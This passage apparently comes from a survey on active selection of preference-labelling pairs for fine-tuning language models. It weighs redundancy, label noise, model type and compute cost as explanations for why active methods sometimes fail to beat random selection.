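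Redundancy has better support as an explanation. Melo and colleagues counted the repeated prompts and added a term to prevent them, after which their method saved labels where it had previously failed to. In Clarke's experiment, redundancy instead hurt random selection, which wasted labels on copied pairs. Random selection is hardest to beat when the pool is varied and most pairs are about equally useful. Online DPO may come close to this, since the current model keeps writing new responses. However, the 30 models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also supplied plenty of variety, and choosing pairs with a clear gap still helped greatly. Perhaps the gaps between responses from one small model are too narrow for the margin step in Oh and colleagues' rule to help.

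Label noise explains why answer entropy fails on human comparisons, but it can't explain every negative result. The dueling-bandit rules did worse than random selection even though the researchers had chosen their judge and its scoring method for label quality. The better explanation for that result is the kind of model the labels were used to train. InfoMax used the same prompts, responses and judge in both tests, but it did worse than random selection only when the data was used to fine-tune a language model.

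Oh and colleagues gave active and random selection the same number of labels. This comparison favours active selection because it ignores the extra computing time, yet random selection remained competitive. As in the robot studies, slow selection is easier to justify when each label takes an expert five minutes than when a model supplies it in seconds.
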